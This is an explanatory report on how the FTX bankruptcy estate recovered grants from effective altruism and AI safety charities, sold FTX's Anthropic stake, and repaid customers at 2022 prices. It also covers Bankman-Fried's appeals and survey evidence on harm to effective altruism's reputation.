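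By mid-2024 some grantees had begun to ask whether repayment would help anyone. The estate's plan projected that ordinary creditors would receive more than the full value of their claims, measured at November 2022 prices. *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors*, written anonymously by someone whose organization the estate's lawyers had contacted, argued that a charity that returned a grant would usually become a creditor for the same amount, so the estate would have to pay it back and the exchange would be pointless. It also suggested that any money left over would go toward government fines.

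A commenter pointed out a serious weakness in this argument. The charity gave FTX nothing in return for the grant, and an insolvent company should be paying its creditors instead of making donations, so a court might well decide that the charity had no claim. The author was not a lawyer and had taken much of the legal explanation from an AI chatbot. The author also acknowledged that a charity that signed a settlement had probably given up any such claim. Many customers did not consider themselves fully compensated, because "full" repayment did not account for the rise in cryptocurrency prices after November 2022.

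ARC did not use its exception. In 2024 it reported that it had returned the grant to the estate, minus legal and administrative expenses.

### Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures repaid far more. Robinson announced on 13 December 2023 that its UK and US charities had together paid the estate $26,786,503. This equaled everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022.

The US charity's share was about $22.54 million and the UK charity's was $4,246,503. The Charity Commission took no part in the negotiations. The UK trustees told it about their decision after taking independent legal advice.

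The US charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, nearly all of it in 2018. According to comments under a post by Habryka about the settlement, the estate dropped its claim to this older money in return for repayment of all the 2022 money. The US charity therefore repaid about 89 percent of what it had received from Bankman-Fried's companies.

The estate probably gave up very little. The older gifts fell outside the two-year federal lookback period, and much of the money had arrived more than four years before the petition date, which was also too early for many state laws. The estate would also have had to show that Alameda was insolvent when it made the gifts, which was much less clear for 2018 than for 2022. One commenter thought the estate would probably have lost on the 2018 gifts.

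The same commenter thought Effective Ventures had most likely concluded that it had no workable defense for the 2022 money. It might instead have expected to keep some of the money in court but decided that a public fight would do more harm to its reputation. The commenter thought it very unlikely that the US charity had paid to keep documents private. The settlement released it from some duties to hand over information, but the estate kept its right to demand information from the UK charity, which probably had most of the same information.

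The legal explanation is the most convincing. The gifts were recent and came from insolvent companies, which leaves a charity little to dispute except how much to repay. Effective Ventures also had more to lose from a trial than most grantees, since two of its trustees had worked with the FTX Foundation.

Effective Ventures said that part of the settlement money was FTX money it still held, and that the rest came from other donors who knew about and supported this use. It assured new donors that their gifts would not go to the estate, and told its projects that they would not have to contribute anything more. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had covered the cost.

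The court filing gives some idea of who would have suffered without these donors. A commenter who had read it wrote that most of the US money had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and about $750,000 each was for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can, which promotes the pledge to donate a tenth of one's income. That leaves at most $18.5 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, compared with the roughly $29 million the Future Fund had announced for them by June 2022. Unless they received the rest some other way, FTX failed before it had paid them in full.

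### Other charities that repaid

By May 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly's update on the work of Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes this figure from a report by an examiner the bankruptcy court appointed. The figure covers every kind of charity that FTX supported. It probably includes the Effective Ventures settlement, which would make up more than a third of the total.

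Many of these nonprofits described their repayments as voluntary. In December 2022, ProPublica promised to return the $1.6 million it had received from the Bankman-Fried family foundation once it was clear who should get it (ProPublica, 2022), and it reached an agreement with the estate in November 2023. Stanford University pledged to return more than $5.5 million, most of it given for pandemic research, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. It made the pledge after the estate sued Bankman-Fried's parents, who taught there, and accused his father of directing the gifts to the university.

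The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers working on threats to humanity, went through settlement proceedings to return FTX funds. One reader thought this was right both ethically and strategically. These reasons are hard to separate in most of these cases, because a charity that agreed to pay also avoided the cost of a lawsuit it probably would have lost.

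The estate's agreement with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, is an example of how it handled money that had passed through several organizations. The New Venture Fund, a nonprofit, had given GiveWell $1.5 million that originally came from FTX, and GiveWell sent it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024, $125,000 less than half the original sum. In return, the estate would not pursue the charities that ultimately received the money.

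GiveWell paid from unrestricted funds, meaning donations it could spend on anything. The final recipients kept their grants, but GiveWell had less to spend on its other work. If the New Venture Fund paid the same amount, the estate recovered $1.25 million of the original $1.5 million, so the arrangement mostly split the repayment between the two organizations and reduced the total only slightly.

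### The Center for AI Safety

On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court to let it subpoena the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The estate wanted information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to the center in 2022, including any contracts, which might show whether the center had done work for FTX in return. The estate said the center had refused an earlier request, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

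A subpoena legally requires someone to hand over documents or give evidence. It is not a claim for money and doesn't imply that the recipient did anything wrong. According to the *FTX Examiner's Initial Report* (2024), the estate's advisers also used a subpoena to get some 20,000 documents from Silicon Valley Accountants, a firm that had worked for FTX, and found no documentary evidence that the firm had known of any misconduct.

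It is unclear how the dispute ended or whether the center returned any of the money. Cause IQ, which compiles data from nonprofits' tax filings, lists the center's total revenue for 2022 as $6,660,060, which is too little to include both the $6.5 million from FTX and the $5.16 million that Open Philanthropy granted in November. The center may have left out FTX's money because it expected to return it, but it may instead have recorded Open Philanthropy's grant in another year.

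The lack of news about a settlement with the Center for AI Safety is weak evidence that there was none, because one could have gone unnoticed. The estate filed a notice of GiveWell's settlement in early May 2024, and GiveWell prepared answers in case anyone asked about it, but nobody had by the time it wrote its update.

### Lightcone and CFAR

Lightcone received about $4 million in grants from FTX in 2022. Before November, it spent almost all of the money on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (a related site for researchers), and an office for people working on AI safety and effective altruism.

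FTX also put up a $1 million deposit when Lightcone bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and turned it into a conference center called Lighthaven. A neutral escrow company held the deposit during the sale, which closed on 4 November 2022. The money was then due back to FTX, but FTX went bankrupt a week later. The escrow company tried to contact North Dimension, the Alameda subsidiary with the fake online shop, but could not reach anyone.

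The estate sued in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024, claiming that the payments were fraudulent transfers under Section 548. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists four defendants: the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that teaches reasoning skills; Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc.; Lightcone Rose Garden LLC; and the FTX Foundation.

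CFAR was a defendant because it was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor and Lightcone was legally one of its projects, so CFAR could have had to pay for work that Lightcone had done. Habryka had registered a separate company called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. in October 2022, but it had never operated, and its most notable transaction was a $50 deposit he made into its bank account.

The estate said that FTX's companies had made six transfers between 3 March and 3 October 2022, all within the two-year period, and that the defendants had not repaid the money. It also complained that they had ignored its attempts to contact them in 2023.

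Habryka disputed the amount but not the rough dates. He said the $1 million deposit had never belonged to Lightcone, the escrow company still had it, and he had tried to put the estate and the escrow company in touch. Lightcone had offered the estate about $700,000 out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash reserves. He said the offer exceeded the FTX money that Lightcone had neither spent nor legally committed when FTX failed. The estate rejected it without making a counteroffer.

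One forum user asked why Lightcone had not returned the money voluntarily, given how often Habryka had criticized effective altruism's dealings with FTX. He replied that Lightcone had little left to return. It had run out of money after paying for renovations in early 2023 and had been in debt until about the third quarter of that year. He had asked its two largest remaining funders for help with repayment. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing bills.

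Habryka admitted that Lightcone had left some of the estate's messages unanswered. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and he recalled that every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait. They expected the estate to use anything he said against him, and it was not yet clear that the estate was in a position to settle. He later thought this advice was a mistake, and added that "my lawyer told me so" is generally a bad excuse for immoral behavior.

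Lightcone had the better argument about the deposit. If the escrow company still held the money, the estate could collect it from the company, and Lightcone had nothing to give back. The estate's position on the grants was much stronger, because they were recent gifts and having spent the money was no defense.

It is harder to judge whether $700,000 was a fair offer. A commenter calculated that the offer was about 17.5% of the grants, and asked whether it would also have ended the claims against CFAR and the Rose Garden company. If so, Lightcone's own lack of cash would not have been enough to justify the figure. Habryka declined to answer because discussing legal strategy in public could weaken Lightcone's right to keep it confidential.

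The two sides had settled by late 2024. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had returned around half of the money it received from the Future Fund and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. If both shares refer to the $4 million in grants, Lightcone paid the estate about $2 million and its lawyers about $600,000. The $2 million would be nearly three times the amount the estate had refused, before subtracting the estate's own legal costs.

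Lightcone got a discount, whereas GiveWell's share of the bill was half because another organization was liable for the rest. Lightcone also spent far more than GiveWell on lawyers. Habryka said he had put most of his energy for a year into the legal defense, a large loss for an organization with a small staff.

Lightcone could not pay for the settlement alone. Tallinn and an organization linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided $1.7 million, but much of this was an advance on future donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of each grant that the fund's process recommends he make to Lightcone, until he has withheld $1.29 million. Lightcone would need about $2.6 million in recommendations before it could receive full grants again.

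Lightcone's annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million during 2023, after losing the Future Fund's support and as Open Philanthropy was also withdrawing its own. The estate did not sue until May 2024, so the lawsuit did not cause the fall. New donors helped Lightcone get through the year, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each.

By Habryka's rough estimate, repaying FTX accounted for a fifth of Lightcone's lost funding. He treated Lightcone's three main funders in 2022 as equal. Losing two of them removed two-thirds of its funding, and the deal with Tallinn took half of what remained, or another sixth, leaving Lightcone with one-sixth of its earlier funding.

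### Why the estate mostly left small grantees alone

The estate's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, gave the examiner a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. It had started with the largest and worked down, with a smaller firm, Landis, helping on the lesser ones. For the smallest donations, Sullivan & Cromwell concluded that "any potential recoveries would likely be outweighed by the costs" of going further, according to a passage Molly quoted.

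Suppose the estate wants $20,000 back from a student, and its lawyer charges $1,000 an hour. Filing a lawsuit costs $350, as it did in the Lightcone case, but 20 hours of the lawyer's time would use up the whole $20,000. The student might argue that the grant was pay for work, and if she lost, she might have no money to pay with. Suing Effective Ventures for $26.8 million would have taken many more hours, but the legal fees would still have been small compared with the amount at stake.

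The estate gave the court a similar reason for settling with the US half of Effective Ventures. It acknowledged that suing the many smaller recipients the charity had passed FTX's money to would have been uneconomical, and that some of them might have additional defenses. These may have included the protection for later recipients who gave value in good faith. Effective Ventures repaid the 2022 money in full, so the estate had nothing left to collect from those recipients.

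Small grantees could not be sure at the time that the estate would leave them alone. Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment, and did not know the lawyers' cutoff. A letter costs very little to send, and some people will pay when they get one, so the estate could benefit from writing even to grantees it would never sue.

This saved money for creditors but was hard on conscientious people. Someone who took the letter seriously might repay her grant or spend much of it on legal advice, while someone who ignored it kept everything. The Aceso Under Glass blogger received one email claiming to be from the estate, thought it looked like a scam and heard nothing more. When she later tried to return money, the estate didn't answer. A few thousand dollars may have been too little for the lawyers to spend time on, even just to accept a repayment.

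Small grantees could still be sued until November 2024, when the deadline for new lawsuits passed. One commenter then gave away an entire FTX grant, splitting it between GiveWell's fund for its top charities and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people.

### What claims remain

According to White's *Not just one bad apple*, the estate filed more than 30 lawsuits within a few days that November, shortly before the filing deadline. Several were against political committees and nonprofits. The largest political claim White describes was for $15.5 million from One Nation, a conservative nonprofit, and others sought money from groups that support Republican candidates or causes. FTX's executives had given this money to win political influence, and it was unrelated to the Future Fund's AI grants.

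In July 2025 the estate agreed to drop six of these suits, which had sought to recover about $28.75 million in political donations, according to Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd*. Its remaining disputes included much larger ones with former rivals and clients. A month later, the judge rejected a claim of nearly $700,000 by a former customer who had donated money to FTX's charity, because the customer had not shown that anyone later clawed back the donation.

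Grantees whom the estate had not sued by the deadline are fairly safe. Molly's *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (2025) explains that the estate could have sought more time but apparently did not. Neither a demand letter nor negotiations about one would have extended the deadline. However, the estate could still sue a recipient who had signed a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the time limit for suing while the two sides negotiate.

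Grantees outside the United States may have to wait longer for the time limit on claims to expire. A grantee in New Zealand pointed out that the limit there is six years, so it would run until 2028 for grants made in 2022. He doubted that the estate would hire lawyers in New Zealand to recover a small grant, and expected to have better defenses under local law. Another commenter questioned whether a grantee's local time limit would apply, since the bankruptcy was in an American court. The risk is probably tiny for individuals, but an organization abroad with a large FTX grant would have more reason to get legal advice.

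It is unclear whether any claims against charities were still open in December 2026. A claim against an American charity would normally still be open only if the estate had sued by November 2024 or had a tolling agreement with the charity. Among the AI safety organizations discussed here, only the Center for AI Safety has no publicly known outcome, and the estate could still demand the center's $6.5 million only if it had met one of those conditions.

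## FTX's Anthropic shares and the repayment of its customers

The FTX estate made far more from selling FTX's investments than from recovering its donations. By May 2024 it had collected about $70 million from nonprofits. FTX's shares in the AI company Anthropic brought in $1.34 billion, which helped the estate pay customers more than FTX had owed them on the day it went bankrupt. Bankman-Fried has always said that FTX could have repaid everyone, and this result seems at first to support him.

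### The investment

FTX put $500 million into Anthropic in late 2021, soon after Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start the company. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), mutual acquaintances introduced Amodei to Bankman-Fried, and the two shared a concern about the risks of powerful AI. FTX supplied most of the $580 million funding round that Anthropic announced in April 2022.

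The money bought 13.56 percent of Anthropic, which implies that the company was worth about $3.7 billion. By 2024 FTX's stake had fallen to 7.84 percent, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). FTX had not sold any shares, but Anthropic had diluted its stake by issuing new ones to later investors. Some reports, including one by Unchained, say that FTX bought 8 percent, but that is the later figure.

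FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried to withhold votes and a board seat from him, and that Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out to be far worse than he had imagined. Anthropic was therefore more careful about Bankman-Fried's influence than many of the charities he supported. It was also in a safer legal position than those charities, because it had given shares to FTX in return for the money.

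At least part of the $500 million probably came from FTX's customers. Alameda bought the shares through a subsidiary called Clifton Bay. It had mixed customers' deposits with its own money, so it is hard to tell which dollars paid for which investment. But without the deposits, Alameda would have had much less to invest.

### How the estate sold the shares

The estate asked the Delaware bankruptcy court for permission to sell in February 2024. A lawyer for some of the creditors objected, and the estate satisfied him by adding wording about creditors' rights to the order. Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for FTX, told the court that "we are selling everything and putting the money in the bank", according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. Judge John Dorsey approved the plan, and the estate sold the shares in two parts:

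| Agreed | Shares | Price | Largest known purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 29.5 million | $884 million | ATIC, linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund, $500 million; Jane Street, $100 million; a Fidelity fund, $45 million |
| May 2024 | about 15 million | $452 million | G Squared, a venture capital firm, $135 million |
| Total | about 44.6 million | $1.34 billion | |

The March figures come from EconoTimes and from court documents summarized in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The May figures come from a court filing described in BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024). The number of shares in the second sale is an estimate based on the price of about $30 a share that buyers paid in both sales. The $800 million in BeInCrypto's headline is roughly FTX's total proceeds minus its original $500 million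 investment.

Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer, is known to have bought 3.3 million shares for $100 million, or about 7 percent of what the estate sold. It may have bought more in May, but Grigera Naón's report that it spent the whole $1.34 billion can't be right. The same article names the Ford Foundation and the Mubadala vehicle as buyers, and 24 buyers took part in the March sale and more than 20 in the second.

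### What the shares were worth in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market debut, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares, which Anthropic had sold to investors at $83, opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the closing price, the company was worth about $1.7 trillion.

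The shares FTX once owned were worth much less than 7.84 percent of that ($136 billion), because Anthropic issued a great many shares between 2024 and 2026, which left FTX's former shares a smaller part of the company. Three days before the debut, the headline of Grigera Naón's article put their value at $35 billion (the text has "$35 million", evidently a slip). Anthropic was then proposing a price of $70 to $78 a share. If the $35 billion was based on a price in that range, the same shares were worth between $44 billion and $49 billion at the first day's close.

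On that estimate, the buyers' shares were worth more than 30 times what they had paid two and a half years earlier, and Jane Street's $100 million investment was worth more than $3 billion. The stake was worth about five times what FTX had owed all its customers, and nearly twice Bankman-Fried's fortune at its peak. FTX's customers got nothing from the debut. It did enrich Anthropic's founders and staff, and many people in AI safety expect large donations from them.

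### Repaid in full, at 2022 prices

The estate began paying customers in February 2025, starting with those who had claims of $50,000 or less. FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution, of about $900 million, for 31 July 2026. By then the estate had set these total payments, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026):

| Type of claim | Paid so far |
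|---|---|
| Customers of FTX's international and US exchanges | 105% |
| Other ordinary creditors, and people who had lent cryptocurrency | 103% |
| Small claims | 120% |

These rates apply only to claims that the estate or the court has accepted, from people who have proved their identity and met other conditions. Some claims are still in dispute, so not everyone has been paid.

The percentages also depend on how the court valued customers' claims. It converted every customer's coins into dollars at their prices on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Bitcoin was then worth about $16,900, close to its lowest price in two years, partly because FTX had just failed.

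A customer whose only asset on FTX was one bitcoin would have had a claim for $16,900. This counted as a small claim, so she would have received 120 percent of it, or about $20,300. When the first payments went out in early 2025, bitcoin cost around $100,000, so she could have bought back about a fifth of her coin, while someone who had withdrawn one bitcoin a week before the bankruptcy and kept it would still have had all of it. A customer with 20 bitcoins would have had a large claim and received 105 percent, or about $17,700 per coin.

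Customers who had kept dollars on FTX did much better. Those with small claims earned roughly 8 percent a year while they waited. Those with larger claims got their money back plus 5 percent, which is less than they would have earned on US government debt.

Pricing every claim as of one day made sense because creditors who held dollars, bitcoin and hundreds of other tokens had to share one pool of assets, and the court needed a common measure to divide it. If bitcoin holders' claims had grown with the price, those holders would have taken most of the gains and left less for everyone else. FTX also did not have the coins to return. John Ray, the restructuring specialist who replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive, told the judge at Bankman-Fried's sentencing that the international exchange had held 105 bitcoins when it failed, while customers were supposed to have nearly 100,000.

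Customers still had a strong complaint. FTX's terms had promised that the coins remained theirs, so many saw themselves as owners whose property had been taken rather than lenders waiting to be repaid in dollars. Bankman-Fried has used this complaint in his own defense, noting in his latest court filing that some customers objected to receiving cash and missing the rise in prices.

### Was FTX solvent?

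Bankman-Fried argues that FTX had enough assets to cover its debts in November 2022 but could not sell them fast enough. He told The Economist in October 2026 that the collapse was "a run on the bank". On this view, the repayments show that FTX had the assets all along.

The trouble is that the estate repaid 2022 debts with assets at later prices. Suppose an exchange owes a customer one bitcoin but has spent her deposit on shares in a startup:

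| | November 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one bitcoin | $16,900 | $100,000 |
| Value of the startup shares | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| If the exchange owes her $16,900 | $6,900 short | $13,100 left over |
| If it owes her one bitcoin | $6,900 short | $70,000 short |

The exchange was insolvent in 2022 on either measure. It looks solvent in 2025 only because the court froze its debt and the shares tripled in value. FTX had promised customers their coins, so the bottom row is closer to its real obligation. The freeze reduced the bill for the nearly 100,000 missing bitcoins alone from about $10 billion at early 2025 prices to about $1.7 billion.

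FTX's Anthropic shares could not have saved it in 2022. Selling them for the $500 million FTX had paid would have covered about 6 percent of the $8.7 billion it owed customers. Finding a buyer for private shares would also have taken weeks or months, and Alameda's FTT tokens were almost worthless by then.

Bankman-Fried deserves some credit as an investor. He chose Anthropic early, when few people had heard of it, and for reasons that turned out to be sound. But he had made many other bets, and the timing was lucky. Investors rushed into AI companies after the release of ChatGPT, and cryptocurrency prices recovered too. If AI valuations and cryptocurrency prices had fallen instead, customers would have borne the loss.

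### Did the administrators throw money away?

Bankman-Fried also blames the people who took over FTX for selling its assets too cheaply, a complaint he repeated to the New York Times in the week of Anthropic's debut. In hindsight, the estate gave up at least $40 billion by selling the Anthropic shares in 2024. It also sold much of its holding of the cryptocurrency Solana at $64 a token when the market price was around $177, according to *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (Rowe, 2024).

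The Solana discount is easier to defend because the tokens were locked. Buyers could not resell most of them for years and wanted a lower price for taking that risk. Even $64 a token was about four times Solana's price on the petition date.

The estate sold its Anthropic shares at close to the going rate. Buyers paid $1.34 billion for 7.84 percent of the company, which valued it at about $17 billion, and other investors had recently valued it at around $18 billion. Nobody offered the estate a price near the 2026 level, and keeping the shares until the debut would have made customers wait two more years for part of their money.

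The fixed claims also gave the estate a reason to sell. If it had kept the shares and Anthropic had failed, customers would have lost some of their repayment. If the shares had risen sharply in value, customers would have had no automatic right to more than the dollar value of their claims plus interest. Bankruptcy law normally gives any surplus to shareholders, and FTX's largest shareholder was Bankman-Fried. Keeping the shares would therefore have risked customers' repayment for the benefit of the owners, much as Bankman-Fried had risked customers' money.

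The best criticism of the administrators is a narrower one, that they could have looked for a plan that let willing customers keep a share of the Anthropic stake in place of some cash. This would have been awkward because Anthropic was a private company and FTX had hundreds of thousands of customers, most of whom might have preferred the money. But customers' deposits had probably helped buy the shares, and some creditors argued in 2024 that customers should benefit from the stake.

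### The conviction, the appeals and the request for a pardon

In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion, about the total Kaplan found that customers, investors and lenders had lost.

Kaplan rejected the idea that repayment should shorten the sentence. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a lighter punishment because he can now pay it back. The comparison works because the crime was taking the money under false promises, and that crime was complete before anyone knew how the bets would turn out.

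The federal appeals court in New York upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June 2026 and denied him a new trial. The three judges were unanimous and called the evidence "conservatively stated, robust" (Hoffman (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Pardon Desperation Deepens as Second Circuit Denies Appeal*). Given that evidence, his claim that he could have repaid customers in full did not matter, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*.

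Bankman-Fried asked the US Supreme Court on 10 September to review the case. One of the two issues in his petition, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, is whether prosecutors in a case like his should be able to show jurors how much the victims lost. His objection has some logic, because if the prospect of repayment is irrelevant to guilt, the size of the losses might be too. Winning on that point might not free him, though, because the appeals court thought the other evidence was strong.

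The other issue is whether the forfeiture is large enough to violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. He says he will never come close to paying it and that it could leave him unable to support himself after prison. The government's reply was due on 16 November. In late October, the court's docket listed no date for deciding whether to hear the case.

Bankman-Fried is also seeking a pardon from President Trump. In early June he told Li (2026), in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*, that he would welcome one but had not lobbied the White House for it. He applied that same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). Trump had said in January that he did not plan to grant a pardon, and Bankman-Fried was still in federal prison in mid-November.

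## Damage to the reputation of effective altruism and AI safety

The FTX scandal hurt effective altruism's reputation more among its own members than among the general public, most of whom had never heard of the movement. Damage to AI safety's reputation is harder to find, because public concern about AI rose sharply within months of the collapse. But in 2026, critics of Anthropic and opponents of AI regulation were still citing Bankman-Fried to attack both effective altruism and AI safety.

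### Members of the movement

Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for people in effective altruism. The 2022 survey was already open when FTX failed, so in December the group added questions about the collapse. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people, who rated their satisfaction with the movement out of ten and recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. Their average satisfaction had dropped by 0.54 points. Of the 951 who gave both ratings, 43 percent had become less satisfied, 53 percent gave the same score twice and 4 percent had become more satisfied.

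The crisis raised more concerns among members about the movement's institutions than about its ideas. Fifty-eight percent had concerns about the organizations that fund and build the movement, 48 percent about those organizations' leaders, and only 25 percent about the movement's principles. Thirty-one percent had lost substantial trust in leaders or public figures, and 38 percent were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public. Longtermists worried less than people who prioritized global poverty and mental health, even though longtermist projects had lost the most money.

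The half-point drop understates the loss of satisfaction, since very unhappy members tend to leave and stop answering surveys. But the figure also depends on people's memory of how they had felt a month earlier, and a follow-up survey a year later gave reason to doubt such memories. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports that 398 people remembered their satisfaction shortly after the collapse as 6.9 on average, but their answers at the time had averaged 7.4. They may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of early 2023, when more details of the scandal had come out.

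Ratings that people gave at the time are a better guide:

| Survey | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| EA Survey 2020 | 7.26 |
| EA Survey 2022, with answers from before and after the collapse | 7.16 |
| Late 2022, answers after the collapse only | 6.99 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| EA Survey 2024 | 7.11 |

Satisfaction with effective altruism seems to have dipped for a year or more and then mostly recovered. The follow-up survey may slightly exaggerate the dip, because many of its respondents came through the movement's online forum and were less satisfied than those reached by email.

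By the end of 2023, FTX was one of many reasons people gave for being dissatisfied with effective altruism. Of the 304 people who gave reasons, 13 percent named FTX as a very important one, compared with 22 percent for the choice of causes and 20 percent for the movement's leadership. FTX may have contributed to the complaints about leadership, and perhaps made members more willing to voice older complaints. Trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy had also fallen slightly further since December 2022, and 46 percent wanted the movement to change more in response to FTX than it already had.

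Few respondents to surveys of the effective altruism community planned to leave it. In *EA Survey 2022*, 84.1 percent thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and in the 2024 survey 85.9 percent did. People who had already left did not answer either survey, so these figures can't show how many people the FTX collapse drove away.

### Donors, pledges, conferences and the Forum

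Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from the numbers of donors, newsletter subscribers and new pledges after the bankruptcy. Over the previous five years, EA Funds had on average 36 percent more donors in December than in November, but in December 2022 it had only 6 percent more. The movement's newsletter had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month since mid-2020, but it lost about 150 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. New pledges to Giving What We Can were about 70 percent below the previous year's rate for much of 2023.

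The timing suggests that FTX was a cause, but other things changed too. Stock and cryptocurrency prices had fallen, so some large donors had less to give. Publicity for MacAskill's bestselling book *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, had brought in unusual numbers of newcomers, and those numbers would probably have fallen anyway. The board of Effective Ventures also told Giving What We Can to pause its year-end campaigns for legal reasons. FTX caused that pause, but any pledges lost to it don't show that people had turned against the movement.

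New Giving What We Can pledges to donate a tenth of income later recovered, from about 600 in 2023 to about 900 in 2024. The organization attributed the slow growth partly to the wider movement and partly to its own strategy, which had not focused on pledges until early 2024. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* reports a further rise of 24 percent, and its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) puts the 2025 total at about 1,100, with a target of roughly 1,500 for 2026.

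Use of the Effective Altruism Forum is harder to interpret. The forum had 35 percent fewer monthly users in November 2024 than in November 2022, but people coming to read about FTX had raised the 2022 figure. The site's interim head wrote in *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025) that usage had fallen steadily since early 2023. *EA Forum update (June 2025)* describes it as fairly stable in the following months. A two-year decline doesn't look like a reaction to one piece of news, though it could result from a lasting shortage of newcomers.

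Attendance at EA Global, the movement's main conference series, rose in London in 2023 but fell in the San Francisco area. *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) puts the cost of each conference at $2–3.6 million, or $1,500–2,500 per person. The organizers were cutting spending and raising ticket prices, which could have reduced attendance even if just as many people wanted to come.

Most of these measures improved in 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* reports that the number of people using its programs grew by 20–25 percent at every level of involvement, after two years of moderate decline. EA Global had 2,943 attendees, up from 2,294 in 2024. The centre's spending rose by only 0.4 percent, excluding the projects it took over.

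Part of this growth came from expanded programs. The centre held nine EA Summits, which are small regional meetings, instead of three, and their attendance rose from 409 to 1,095. It also redesigned its introductory website, where the number of visitors who viewed three or more pages rose by 30 percent. The number of people who logged in to the Forum, which had no such expansion, rose by 1 percent. The published comparison starts in 2024, a low point, so it can't show whether the movement is larger than it was before FTX failed. The centre's largest locally organized conference is still the one held in Boston in 2022, which had 935 attendees, according to *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (2026).

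### The general public

Very few Americans know enough about effective altruism to hold FTX's collapse against it. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a survey of 6,130 US adults in April 2022, seven months before the bankruptcy. Further polls up to October 2023 found no dramatic rise in awareness, despite the news coverage. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* estimates that about 3 percent had really heard of the movement, or about 1 percent by a stricter test of whether they could explain it.

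Surveys of public awareness need to check whether respondents really know a term, because people often claim to recognize one that merely sounds plausible. Rethink Priorities polled about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025, and 12 percent said they had heard of effective altruism. But 8 percent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Only 1–2 percent showed any real knowledge of effective altruism when asked to explain it.

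Of those who did know of effective altruism, 65–70 percent viewed it positively and 20–28 percent negatively. People who had also heard of FTX rated it 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. This is the best evidence that the scandal hurt the movement's image among outsiders, but it is weak. Only about 50 to 110 people, one or two percent of the sample, knew of effective altruism, and those who follow financial news may differ from the rest in other ways. In an earlier round of the poll, in 2024, nine people mentioned FTX when explaining effective altruism, and all nine disliked the movement.

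Most people had no opinion of effective altruism, so the scandal could not have changed their views much. When Rethink Priorities described effective altruism to people who had never heard of it, 57 percent liked the idea and 7 percent disliked it. Awareness of the scandal was also fading. About 16 percent had heard of FTX, down from 19 percent in mid-2024, and 20 percent had heard of Bankman-Fried.

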